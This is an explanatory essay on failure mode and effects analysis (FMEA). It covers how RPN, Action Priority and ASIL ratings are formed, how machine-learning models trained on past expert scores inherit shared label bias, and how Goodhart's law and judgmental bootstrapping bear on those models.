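# Goodhart's law and learned models that rank failure modes in safety analysis

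## How failure modes are scored, and how models came to score them

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for the ways a product or process can fail before it does. A team lists the failure modes, which are the specific ways a part, process step or function can fail. The team records the cause and effect of each one, rates its risk, and works on the highest-rated ones first. In recent years, engineers have begun to use machine-learning models for part of the rating. Goodhart's law, which began as a British economist's remark about monetary policy, describes a problem with using any such rating to guide decisions. A number tends to lose its connection with what it measured once people use it as a means of control.

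The method is much older than the models. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) recount in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* that the US armed forces first formalised it in 1949. NASA's contractors used versions of it in the 1960s, Ford brought it into car-making in the 1970s, and suppliers working under IATF 16949, the car industry's quality standard, must now use it. Hospitals, food producers and chip makers use it too.

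### A worksheet and its ratings

Most worksheets have three ratings, each usually from 1 to 10. Severity (S) measures how bad the effect is. Occurrence (O) measures how often the failure or its cause arises. Detection (D) measures how hard it is for existing checks to catch the problem before it does harm, so a high detection rating, despite its name, means that the failure is hard to catch. The product of the three is the risk priority number, RPN = S × O × D, which ranges from 1 to 1,000 when each rating runs from 1 to 10.

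Take a factory that fits electric windows into car doors. Part of its worksheet might look like this (the entries are invented for illustration):

| Failure mode | Effect | Current check | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker leaves the pinch sensor unplugged | Closing window does not stop on a hand or neck | Automatic test of every door | 10 | 10 | 2 | 200 |
| Rubber seal sits crookedly | Water drips into the car | Quick look by an inspector | 5 | 5 | 8 | 200 |
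| Brush holder in the motor bends | Window moves slowly | Test of a sample of motors | 6 | 4 | 6 | 144 |
| Switch panel gets scratched | Owner is annoyed | Inspection under a bright lamp | 2 | 7 | 3 | 42 |

The scratch correctly ranks last, but the sensor and the seal tie for first. ReliaMag's *How to Prioritize Failure Modes When the Fix Is Out of Reach*, an article for plant engineers, uses the same two sets of ratings, 5-5-8 and 10-10-2, to warn against treating equal products as equal risks. The crooked seal is a moderate nuisance that usually gets past the inspector. The sensor is left unplugged very often, which could kill a child, and only one test station can catch the mistake before it reaches the customer. If somebody switches that station off for a shift, the detection rating of 2 no longer holds. The two failures also have different causes to address, so a water test would help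 with the seal, while the sensor needs a connector that a worker cannot leave open.

Practitioners have long known about this problem. Quality Digest (2020) gives a similar pair, 10-8-3 and 3-8-10, and reports that the older automotive method put any severity of 9 or 10 in a "legal zone" that required attention regardless of the RPN. A team that follows such a rule will not overlook the sensor, but it needs the rule because the RPN alone is not enough to set priorities. Part of the reason is that the ratings are ordinal (an 8 ranks above a 4 without meaning twice as much), so multiplying them has no firm basis.

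The ratings are supposed to come from written scales. ReliaMag advises teams to match each rating to the criteria in their chosen method and record the evidence, instead of debating whether a failure feels like a seven or an eight. Occurrence ratings can be fairly concrete, since some scales are based on incidents per thousand vehicles. A new product has no incidents to count yet, so its rating depends on the judgement of the people present.

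### Action Priority and ASIL

In 2019 two trade bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the Verband der Automobilindustrie (VDA) in Germany, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with Action Priority (AP). AP keeps the three ratings but does not multiply them. Slides introducing the handbook (AIAG and VDA, 2019) describe a single table that assigns a high, medium or low priority to each of the 1,000 combinations of S, O and D, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. By that order, the unplugged sensor clearly ranks above the crooked seal. If the priority is high, the team must either recommend an action or, as the software vendor Relyence's manual *FMEA AP (Action Priority)* explains, document why the current controls are acceptable. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another widely used FMEA standard, has since adopted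 AP, though many firms outside the car industry still rank by RPN.

The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) comes from a separate procedure, the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Analysts consider a malfunction in a particular driving situation, such as a sudden loss of power steering on a motorway. They rate how badly it could hurt people, how often a car is in that situation, and whether the driver could still avoid the harm. A table converts the three ratings into either QM, which requires only ordinary quality management, or a level from A to D, with D the strictest. The level determines how rigorously the manufacturer must design and test the system, so a rating one step too low can remove a lot of required work.

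RPN, AP and ASIL each combine a few human judgements, in different ways, into a ranking or a class. AP and ASIL avoid some of the problems caused by multiplying ratings, but they can't correct a severity rating that the team got wrong.

### Two kinds of ranking model

Doing all this by hand is slow. Younus and colleagues describe FMEA as labour-intensive and subjective because it depends on brainstorming among experts. The results sit in free-text documents that are hard to update, and many firms treat the worksheet as a compliance exercise and don't reopen it after the design review. These complaints are the usual starting point for people who build ranking models, which are learned models whose output engineers use to score or order failure modes.

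One kind of ranking model is a classifier trained on a firm's own past worksheets or complaints. Sader and colleagues describe one in *Enhancing Failure Mode and Effects Analysis Using Auto Machine Learning* (2020). They built it with CLAAS Hungária, a maker of farm machinery, for the feeder house, the unit that carries crops from the cutting head into a combine harvester. The plant in Hungary ships feeder houses to Germany for final assembly. When workers there find a defect, they file a claim with a part number, a damage code, a description in their own words, the repair time and the cost.

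A quality engineer in Hungary used to read each claim and assign the ratings. CLAAS's version of the RPN replaces detection with "impact", rated from 1 to 3, so the maximum score is 300. Impact covers the repair effort and the damage to the company's reputation. A claim that scores above 160 goes to a team that follows a formal problem-solving procedure called 8D. Many lower-scoring claims lead only to a new line on the shop-floor checklist.

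The researchers had experienced engineers check and re-rate one year of claims, 1,532 in all. These ratings became the labels, the past expert scores that a model is trained to reproduce. The researchers then used Google AutoML, a commercial tool, to train a separate classifier for each of the three ratings and a fourth to predict which manufacturing process caused the defect. For a new claim, the system predicts severity, occurrence and impact and multiplies them. It estimates the ratings CLAAS's engineers would have given rather than measuring how dangerous the defect is. Other groups have taken the same approach with different tools. *Risk assessment in machine learning enhanced failure mode and effects analysis* (2023), for instance, describes a method that uses WEKA, a standard machine-learning package, to predict failure risk from historical FMEA data.

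The other kind of ranking model is a general language model, like those behind ChatGPT, which the user does not train. The engineer writes a prompt with the rating scale, a description of the failure mode and perhaps a few rated examples, and the model outputs ratings, often with a justification. Younus and colleagues review several such systems, built on Gemini and on GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. In the reviewed work, language models were good at proposing failure modes, including some that human analysts had missed, but less consistent at rating S, O and D.

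The choice of examples matters a lot. In *FMEA Builder*, Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues (2024) describe an IBM system that draws on a library of 714 FMEAs that experts wrote for industrial equipment. The user types a short description of a machine, the software finds the most similar machines in the library, and the user ticks the ones that are comparable. The software then copies their entries into the prompt, and the language model drafts the new document. The system lists components and the places where failures occur, but does not assign ratings. If the same retrieval step also put old ratings into the prompt, the language model would be more like a classifier trained on a firm's past scores, except that it would get those scores from the prompt instead of from training. Even without examples, opinions in its training text about what is dangerous still influence a language model's output.

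### What the builders hope to gain

The most obvious attraction of a trained model is speed, since it can very probably score a claim faster than an engineer can read it. CLAAS wanted to rank claims as soon as they came in, because a defect that reaches Germany is expensive to fix. Younus and colleagues also expect data from operation and maintenance to update the risk model continuously, so that the worksheet no longer goes out of date once production starts.

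A second hope is that learned models will reduce the dependence on particular experts. Lynch and colleagues point out that an FMEA takes a group of highly trained experts, and that some operators of critical infrastructure cannot afford or find them. A model that has learned a good team's judgement could be used at a plant that has no such team, or after the team retires.

Builders of these models stress consistency more than any other benefit, and it is also the one that needs the most care. Sader and colleagues imagine two engineers scoring the same claim. One gives it 160 points and sends it towards the 8D procedure. The other remembers different cases, gives it 140, and only flags it to production management. A model gives the same claim the same score every time, and the researchers conclude that this removes the uncertainty.

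The model removes the disagreement between the engineers in the example, but it is still unknown which of them was right. If past scores scatter around the true risk, some too high and some too low, a model that learns from many of them will average out much of the scatter and may well be more accurate than a single engineer on a bad day. If the whole team has always underrated a certain sort of defect, the model will consistently underrate it too, and there will no longer be a dissenting colleague to question the score.

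Younus and colleagues list several challenges for AI in FMEA: scarce or noisy failure data, technical jargon, model output that comes without an explanation, the need to rebuild a model for each industry, and the effort of fitting it into existing software. These are all obstacles to getting a good score from the model. The list leaves out how people behave once the score determines how much work they have.

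### Goodhart's law

Monetary history helps fill that gap. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and needed something they could steer in the meantime, so they set targets for the quantity of money. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of the relationships between these measures and income had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen.

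Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, commented on this in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies the paper, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", as the first to refer to Goodhart's law. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

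In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, and grants that the oil shock and the property crash of those years would have disturbed the relationships anyway. The best performer among several candidates has also usually had some luck, so it would probably have done a little worse later even if no bank had targeted it. The law is therefore better read as a warning about a tendency than as a law like those of physics.

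The mechanism is still plausible. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularities can be genuine. They depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and a new rule changes those institutions. In FMEA, a strong written description of an inspection may go together with a strong inspection as long as engineers write them to inform each other. Once the description determines whether they must redesign the part, engineers have a reason to write it differently.

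Goodhart's law can take effect in more ways when a learned model ranks failure modes. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that training a model means optimising a measure, so the measure is a target from the start. For a ranking model, the pressure comes at two stages. During training, the software adjusts the model to bring its output closer to the expert scores. Afterwards, engineers adjust the model's inputs to influence its rankings.

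Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study the later kind of pressure in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*. They consider a model trained on clean data whose inputs people then manipulate because they know the model will be used to assess them. If an input has weight *b* in the model and the cost of shifting it rises with the square of the shift, people will shift it by an amount proportional to *b*. The model multiplies that shift by *b* again, so the error from this input grows with *b*², and the total error grows with the sum of the squared weights. The inputs that the model relies on most therefore add the most error. A model can also pass every test on past data and still go wrong in use, because the manipulation begins only after the model is in place.

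### The chain from risk to data

A failure mode passes through these stages: real risk, expert score, model score, priority, action and new data. The new data then go into the next version of the model, forming a loop. Each step from one stage to the next can introduce a different fault.

Nobody observes the real risk of a failure mode directly, so an expert's score serves as a measurable proxy for it. The error to check for in these scores is label bias, which is an error in the same direction across a whole class of cases. If mechanical engineers routinely underrate software faults, for example, asking more mechanical engineers would not correct the error.

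A model trained on expert scores reproduces the experts' errors along with their knowledge, and it has little to learn from where examples are few. The tool that CLAAS used needed at least fifty claims for each rating, so the researchers left the rare severities of 8 to 10 out of the training data.

The score becomes a priority when a threshold or an AP table sorts it and a person signs off on the result. That person may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook what it leaves out.

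A failure mode's priority is meant to lead to action. The *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), a summary by the VDA's quality management centre (VDA QMC), describes how the team assigns a responsible person and a deadline, carries out the action, documents it and confirms that it worked. Teams normally re-rate the failure mode afterwards and expect a lower number. Goodhart's law applies most directly here, because a team can lower the number by making the failure rarer or by describing the same controls more favourably. Design software that searches for low scores can exploit the difference between a lower score and a safer design much more aggressively than an engineer would. This is usually called overoptimisation, which means pushing a proxy so far that the real goal stops improving or gets worse.

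Finally, acting on the ranking produces new data, but inspectors learn most about the failure modes they inspected because of the ranking and little about the rest. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes are known only for cases selected by an earlier decision. At CLAAS, the checklists on the shop-floor screens can show the ten issues with the highest RPN at any moment, so workers look for those ten defects. Sader and colleagues recommend retraining the model as more claims accumulate.

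## How well past expert scores track real failures

A model trained on old worksheets treats the ratings in them as correct answers. Those ratings are hard to check because a team rates a failure mode before it happens and then tries to prevent it. If the failure never occurs, the team may have overrated it or prevented it. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) knew of no earlier study that had formally tested whether FMEA results are valid.

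Their study, like most in this section, took place in hospitals. Patient care depends more on people than machinery does, so engineers may well rate machine parts more accurately than clinicians rate steps in care. But the two groups probably have similar habits of judgement.

### Two hospital teams and three years of incidents

Shebl and her colleagues recruited two teams from two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Both teams analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, intravenous antibiotics that staff monitor with blood tests because too high a dose can damage the kidneys. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, one pharmacist and one nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. The doctoral thesis behind the paper, Shebl's *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2010), gives a fuller account.

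The first of the researchers' four tests checked whether the teams had described the process correctly. Shebl followed pharmacists on their ward visits for two weeks, watched nurses prepare the drugs and spent two days in the laboratories. Her flowchart had the same main steps as the teams' charts, so the teams passed this test.

For the second test, the researchers asked 56 colleagues who had not joined the teams to review the finished worksheets. Only three replied, all of them senior doctors. One was satisfied, and one questioned the evidence behind the rating scales. The third named failures that the team had missed, such as not checking for allergies, and thought some of the listed failures deserved a much higher priority. Three replies are too few to conclude much from.

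The third test compared the worksheets with the trust's incident database. A search covering January 2006 to January 2009 found 52 reports about the two drugs, 22 of them within the scope of the analysis. Thirteen of the 22 described a type of failure that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two concerned a prescription for the wrong route (into a vein or by mouth, for instance) and seven concerned omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. Both teams had listed possible causes of an omitted dose, such as a drug being out of stock, so a looser definition of a match might have added a few more. The thesis reports nearly the same result, with 14 matches among 23 incidents.

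The researchers then checked whether the teams' ratings rose and fell with those of the staff who had reported the incidents, and found practically no relationship. The thesis reports rank correlations of −0.174 for severity and −0.092 for occurrence, with p-values of 0.417 and 0.766. A p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least that strong by chance if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. The paper mistakenly prints the p-values, rounded to 0.42 and 0.77, as the correlations and describes both as not significant. A correlation of 0.77 across 13 pairs would be strong and clearly significant.

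That result is weak because the numbers are small and the reporters used so little of their scale, marking every incident as either "no harm" or "minor harm". The teams mostly rated the same failures between 5 and 7 for severity. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the reporters had seen what happened to the patient, whereas the teams were perhaps imagining the worst. That is plausible but incomplete, because the facilitators had asked both teams to score the most common expected effect. The teams also expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, while the reporters mostly expected them about once a year.

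### What an incident database can settle

Staff report only a small part of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which a hospital's reporting system picked up about 6% of the adverse events reviewers found in patients' records. In other studies, nurses estimated that they and their colleagues report 25% to 63% of medication errors, and spontaneous reports captured only 1% of prescribing errors.

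In one example from the thesis, one team thought that staff would fail to interpret a blood result correctly once every year or two, and another thought that this happened every week. Which team was right depends on how many of these errors staff report. The database held three such incidents in three years, which fits the first team's estimate if staff report every error. If they report only 2%, one report a year means about 50 errors a year, or roughly one a week, and the second team was right.

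The database can show that a team forgot a failure mode, but not that it overrated how often one happens. A single genuine report of an omitted dose proves that staff sometimes omit doses, so the study's firmest finding is that omitted doses were missing from the analysis. This gap also matters for ranking models, because a failure mode that nobody wrote down has no label.

### When two groups rate the same process

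Another way to test expert scores is to see whether different experts give the same ones. If two competent teams disagree widely, at least one of them must be wrong, though agreement doesn't prove that a score is right.

Shebl's two teams each listed 50 failure modes, and only 17 appeared on both lists. None of the 17 had the same RPN. Some of the pairs were far apart:

| Failure mode | RPN, team 1 | RPN, team 2 |
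|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Drug is out of stock | 16 | 210 |
| Prescriber writes the wrong dose | 80 | 160 |
| Nurse gives the dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Nobody checks the blood results | 168 | 280 |

The RPNs for the shared failures add up to 1,165 for the first team and 4,518 for the second. Much of the difference arises because the second team generally scored higher, giving 16 of the 17 failures a higher RPN. The teams agreed somewhat better on the order, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. Generally higher scores would do no harm if teams used only the order, but many use a fixed threshold. *Real-time gated proton therapy* (Koh, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiotherapy departments often treat an RPN of 125 as the limit of acceptable risk. With that limit, the first team would have acted on one of the 17 shared failures and the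 second team on 16.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a cancer clinic in North Carolina. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, Bright, Foster and colleagues (2022) studied a treatment in which cameras track the surface of the skin while the patient holds a deep breath to reduce radiation damage to the heart. Six staff members with thorough training in FMEA mapped the process, listed 57 failure modes and scored 165 combinations of cause and effect. Five colleagues then scored the same list after a 30-minute briefing. The two groups' average RPNs differed significantly for only 5% of the 165 items, and their average severity scores did not differ significantly for any.

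A significance test at the usual level flags about 5% of comparisons even when there is no difference, so the two groups were indistinguishable on this measure. But with so few raters, each test could detect only a large difference. The overall averages do suggest one, since the mean RPN was 68 in the first group and 95 in the second. The first group had considered acting on all 33 items that scored above 92, which was already more than the clinic could handle. The second group's median was 96, so the same threshold would have included more than half of its list.

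The second group also worked from the first group's list, so the study could not show whether that group would have thought of the same failures. Shebl's teams had to write their own lists, and much of their disagreement was over what to include. The two studies are compatible, because colleagues in one clinic may score the same list similarly on average, while teams that write their own lists can produce very different worksheets.

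Koh and colleagues measured how closely three medical physicists at a proton therapy centre in Singapore agreed when rating 96 failure modes. For each stage of treatment, they calculated the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give nearly the same scores and close to 0 when their scores have little in common. Agreement on severity was very good, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.95. Agreement on occurrence (0.56 to 0.89) and detection (0.58 to 0.95) depended heavily on the stage.

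Many worksheets don't record such disagreement. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026), small teams at a Finnish children's hospital discussed each rating until everyone agreed, with no individual scoring, which left one number per rating. Someone who later trains a model on that worksheet can't tell whether the team agreed at once or argued for half an hour.

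### What multiplication does to a disagreement

The fourth test in Shebl's study examined the RPN formula itself, using objections from Bowles (2005), *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis*. The basic objection is the familiar one that ordinal ratings shouldn't be multiplied, and the occurrence scale that Shebl's teams used illustrates the problem. A rating of 3 means one event in 15,000 and a rating of 8 means one in eight, so the second event is almost 1,900 times as frequent. But changing the 3 to an 8 makes the RPN only 2.7 times as large.

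Multiplying also produces an uneven scale. The 1,000 possible combinations of S, O and D give only 120 different RPNs between 1 and 1,000. No RPN is a multiple of 11, for example, and the highest value below 1,000 is 900. Most combinations have RPNs near the bottom of the scale. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, points out that even an RPN of 360 is higher than the RPNs of 862 of the 1,000 combinations.

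Ties are common because risk priority numbers (RPNs) can take so few values. The RPNs 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 combinations of ratings, and Wheeler lists fifteen combinations that give 360.

Bowles's objection about uneven sensitivity matters most when raters disagree. A one-point change in one rating changes the RPN by the product of the other two. The unplugged pinch sensor and the crooked window seal from the car-door worksheet, which tie at 200, show the effect:

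| Change to the ratings | Sensor (10-10-2) | Seal (5-5-8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| Severity one point lower | 180 | 160 |
| Occurrence one point lower | 180 | 160 |
| Detection one point higher | 300 | 225 |

For the sensor, a one-point change in the detection rating changes the RPN by 100, while a one-point change in severity changes it by only 20. A one-point disagreement about the test station's reliability therefore affects the RPN five times as much as one about how badly a child could be hurt. If every rating could be off by one point, the sensor's RPN could be anywhere from 81 to 300 and the seal's anywhere from 112 to 324, so the RPN gives no basis for deciding which to fix first.

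Errors in the three ratings may also be correlated. A rater who finds a failure frightening may exaggerate its severity, occurrence and detection ratings, and multiplying them compounds the exaggeration. The usual RPN calculation assumes that the three ratings are independent. Mahmoudvand, Maccioni and colleagues (2025) propose a probability model that allows for dependence between them in *Probability Distribution of Risk Priority Numbers in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*.

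Wheeler concludes that RPNs are worthless and that teams should never calculate them. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026), specialists in proton therapy, take a more moderate position in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*. They accept the objections about ordinal scales and ties, and cite a study in which the RPNs of experienced assessors varied by a factor of ten. They still use the RPN to compare ways of checking a treatment plan, but only to find broad patterns within one workflow, using one set of scoring rules. They advise against drawing conclusions from the rank of a single failure mode. That seems a reasonable compromise, but most FMEA teams, and the models that imitate them, use the RPN to rank single failure modes.

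### Scatter and shared bias

A short calculation shows why averaging removes scatter but not label bias. Suppose that the correct rating for a failure mode is *r*. A rater gives *r* + *b* + *e*, where *b* is an error that everyone in the group shares and *e* is that rater's own deviation, which is as likely to be too high as too low. If individual deviations have a variance of σ², the average of *n* independent raters has an expected squared error of

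*b*² + σ²/*n*.

Suppose that raters scatter by about two points (σ = 2) and that the whole group underrates a class of failures by two points (*b* = −2). The expected squared error is then 8 for one rater, 5 for the average of four and 4.04 for the average of a hundred. Almost all of the scatter has gone, but none of the bias has. (Averaging ordinal ratings is open to Bowles's objection too, but the same thing happens on any scale.)

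The same holds for a model that learns from many past scores. This makes the studies of agreement less reassuring, because agreement statistics measure scatter and can't detect a bias that all the raters share. If three physicists all rate a failure two points too low, the intraclass correlation is just as high as if all three were right.

Agreement within one profession can fall sharply when people from another add their ratings. At the Singapore centre, three radiation therapists (the staff who operate the machines and position the patients) rated two of the stages that the physicists had rated. Adding their scores cut the intraclass correlation for detection, a measure of agreement between raters, from 0.95 to 0.39 in one stage and from 0.89 to 0.30 in the other. The physicists' close agreement evidently did not mean that the right answer was obvious to everyone who did the work.

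Bright and colleagues found the same split. When they regrouped their raters by profession, physicists and therapists differed significantly on detection for 44% of the items, on severity for 19% and on occurrence for 3%, even though the samples were small. The difference between professions also helps explain why the two original groups had agreed so well. Each group had three therapists and two physicists, so any bias that came with a profession affected both averages about equally.

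Professional role is the best documented source of shared bias. The physicists in the American clinic gave higher scores than the therapists on nearly every item, and the significant differences were mostly in steps that therapists carried out alone. The therapists may have underrated their own mistakes, or the physicists may not have known how therapists catch them, but the study doesn't show which. The two professions agreed on the occurrence ratings. Both had access to the same error data, which the department discussed at quarterly meetings, and sharing data may bring ratings closer together. But if staff report few errors, both professions could be wrong by the same amount.

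Team members' roles also affect what goes on the worksheet. In Shebl's study, the team with a laboratory manager listed laboratory analysis as a separate step, and the team with four pharmacists listed pharmacy review twice.

Memorable accidents are another likely source. The American clinic began its analysis after an error involving bolus, a layer of material that staff place on the patient's skin during treatment. The error was the first major problem with the new camera system. Three of the seven failure modes the clinic then chose to address came from the step in which staff record the bolus surface. Bright and colleagues acknowledge that the accident may have influenced the scores. The staff may also have learned something true from it, because bolus does make the procedure more complicated. One case isn't enough to separate the two explanations. Omitted doses may show the opposite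 problem, since a missed dose attracts little attention and a team could easily forget it.

The evidence is weakest for anchoring on the previous worksheet, which none of these studies tested directly. Anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards the first number they see, is well established in psychology, so an engineer who sees a severity of 6 on last year's worksheet will probably hesitate to write a 9. Bright's second group received blank score sheets, so its members could not copy the earlier ratings, but they did inherit the list of failure modes. The clinic planned to pass its templates on to other clinics in the same health system, so any failure mode missing from the original list could be missing there too.

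If anchoring is common, a firm also has less data than it appears to. When engineers mostly leave the old numbers in place, ten annual revisions of a worksheet amount to little more than one judgement of each failure mode, and averaging them removes hardly any of the first team's error.

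## What a model learns from past scores

A ranking model can reproduce a team's ratings very accurately and still put the wrong failure mode first. A little algebra shows why. Let *x* stand for everything the model receives about a failure mode, such as the part number, the damage code and a written description. The score that an expert once gave it is

*y* = *r*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) + *e*.

This is the sum used above for a group of raters: the correct rating, the experts' shared error, and random error, which averages zero. The only change is that the shared error may now vary by type of failure.

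### What training recovers

Least-squares training looks for the function *f* whose outputs have the smallest average squared distance from the past scores. Random error is unrelated to anything in *x*, so that average splits into two parts:

E[(*y* − *f*(*x*))²] = E[(*f*(*x*) − *r*(*x*) − *b*(*x*))²] + σ²,

where E means the average over all failure modes and σ² is the variance of *e*. No choice of *f* changes σ². The other part falls to zero when *f*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + *b*(*x*). With enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore arrives at the real rating plus the shared error. The random errors cancel and the bias stays.

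A classifier, such as those at CLAAS, instead estimates how likely the experts are to give each possible rating and then picks one. It still reproduces the experts' habits, because it learns only from their ratings.

Even a bigger archive or a better algorithm can't separate real severity, *r*, from the experts' bias, *b*, using the scores alone. If the real severity of software faults were two points higher than everyone thinks, and the experts' bias were two points lower, every score in the archive would be the same.

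A model can learn a bias in past scores only if the bias correlates with its inputs. If engineers rate more harshly on Friday afternoons but the model never receives the date, their harshness only adds noise. A bias of the same size for every failure mode can push scores across a fixed threshold, but it doesn't change their order. A bias distorts the ranking when it varies with a feature the model can recognise. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) gives an illustrative example in which a company wants to predict the causes of its production delays. Operators record each cause from a short list, and they almost never choose "operator error". A model trained on those records would almost never predict it either, and the company might buy new tools when its operators needed better training.

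### Why a held-out test misses the bias

Developers usually test a model on scores that they kept out of training, which is a good way to find out whether it has merely memorised its examples. But the held-out scores come from the same experts, so they contain the same bias, and the formula above applies to them too. A model that outputs *r* + *b* has the lowest possible average squared error on the test, σ², while a model that output the real risk, *r*, would have an error of σ² plus the average of *b*².

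Suppose that an archive holds 500 ratings of mechanical faults and 500 of software faults. The mechanical faults deserve a severity of 6, and the engineers rate them at 6 on average. The software faults deserve an 8, but the engineers share a bias of −3 and rate them at 5 on average. Individual ratings scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of one point. With 500 examples of each, a trained model would come within about a tenth of a point of the engineers' averages, so it would output roughly 6 and 5. The average squared errors are then:

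| Who gives the rating | Error against held-out expert ratings | Error against real severity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 1 | 4.5 |
| One engineer | 2 | 5.5 |
| Somebody who knows the real severity | 5.5 | 0 |

The model scores best on the held-out test and the person who is always right scores worst, even though the model ranks every mechanical fault above every software fault, the reverse of the correct order. The model is also closer to the truth than the engineer in the middle row, because it doesn't have the engineer's random error. But if that error follows a bell curve, the engineer would by luck rank a software fault above a mechanical one about a quarter of the time, while the model never would.

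### A measured case from health care

Measuring label bias requires a second, independent measure of what the label stands for. Worksheets rarely contain one, but American health records did. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial model that health systems used to pick patients for an extra-care programme meant for people with the greatest medical needs. Insurance records contain medical costs but not medical need, and the developers had trained the model to predict costs as a proxy for need.

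Cost was a biased label. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing it against held-out costs would have revealed little wrong. The researchers could see the problem because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results. At the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. If equal scores had meant equal illness, 46.5% of the patients above that score would have been Black, instead of 17.7%.

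The researchers then trained a new model on the same inputs to predict the number of active chronic conditions. This nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring group. The original algorithm had worked as designed, and the problem was the developers' choice of what to predict.

Something similar could happen with failure modes. According to Sader and colleagues, CLAAS's severity rating covers both the cost of fixing a defect and the danger to the operator. The trained models receive several cost figures for each claim. Nobody has measured whether the engineers tend to underrate defects that are dangerous but cheap to fix, but if they do, the models could learn the same habit from these figures.

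### When the model beats the expert

The trained model in the worked example was more accurate than the engineer it imitated. Psychologists found long ago that this happens with real experts too. Their technique, called judgmental bootstrapping, is to fit a simple formula to an expert's past judgements and then use the formula in place of the expert. Judgmental bootstrapping is the best argument for training a model on past scores, because it needs no record of outcomes.

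Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, compared 29 clinical psychologists with formulas fitted to their own judgments. Each psychologist had used personality questionnaire results to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses, and then checked both against the diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated .31. Formulas fitted to only a tenth of the patients were still more accurate than their psychologists on the rest in 72% of the comparisons.

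An equation from this field, called the lens model, shows where the gain comes from. The expert's correlation with the outcome is

*G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²),

and the formula's correlation is simply *G* *R*ₑ. *R*ₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum could predict the outcome, and *G* how closely the expert's own weighting agrees with that best one. *R*ₛ measures how closely the expert sticks to a weighting at all. *C* covers any valid insight that a weighted sum cannot express.

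Goldberg's averages were *R*ₑ = .46, *G* = .68, *R*ₛ = .77 and *C* = .08. The formula's accuracy is .68 × .46 = .31. Inconsistency reduces this to .24 for the psychologist, and special insight adds back about .05, for a total close to the observed .28. Modelling an expert therefore removes the loss from *R*ₛ, which is the counterpart of the random error *e*. It doesn't remove the loss from shared misconceptions, which lower *G* for the formula and the expert alike. Goldberg quotes a 1965 book by Cronbach and Gleser, which warns that if judges share misconceptions, a model of them will also weight the information wrongly.

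Later work supports the general finding but suggests the gain is modest. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from forecasting hail to predicting bankruptcy. The formula did better than the person in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was .07. The gain was .12 for novices and only .03 for experts (95% confidence interval −.07 to .10). After correction for measurement error, in a slightly smaller set of studies, the average gain rose to .23 and experts benefited more than novices, so the evidence doesn't settle which group gains more.

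The formulas may also not capture much expertise. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes tests in which researchers kept the direction of each input but chose its weight at random. On Goldberg's patients, the random formulas averaged a correlation of .30, almost the same as the formulas fitted to the psychologists' judgments. Equal weights did better, at .34, and beat the models of the judges in all five studies Dawes lists. Dawes concludes that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining it. A formula improves on their judgment by adding up sensible inputs the same way every time.

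The case closest to failure analysis is a study in which three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored each biopsy on nine features and then rated the overall severity. All the patients later died, and the severity ratings had practically no relation to how long they had lived. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's data, a model trained to reproduce the pathologists' ratings did very slightly worse than the pathologists themselves. But Dawes reports that the features they had recorded did predict survival when a model was fitted to survival times instead of the ratings.

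### When the advantage carries over to failure modes

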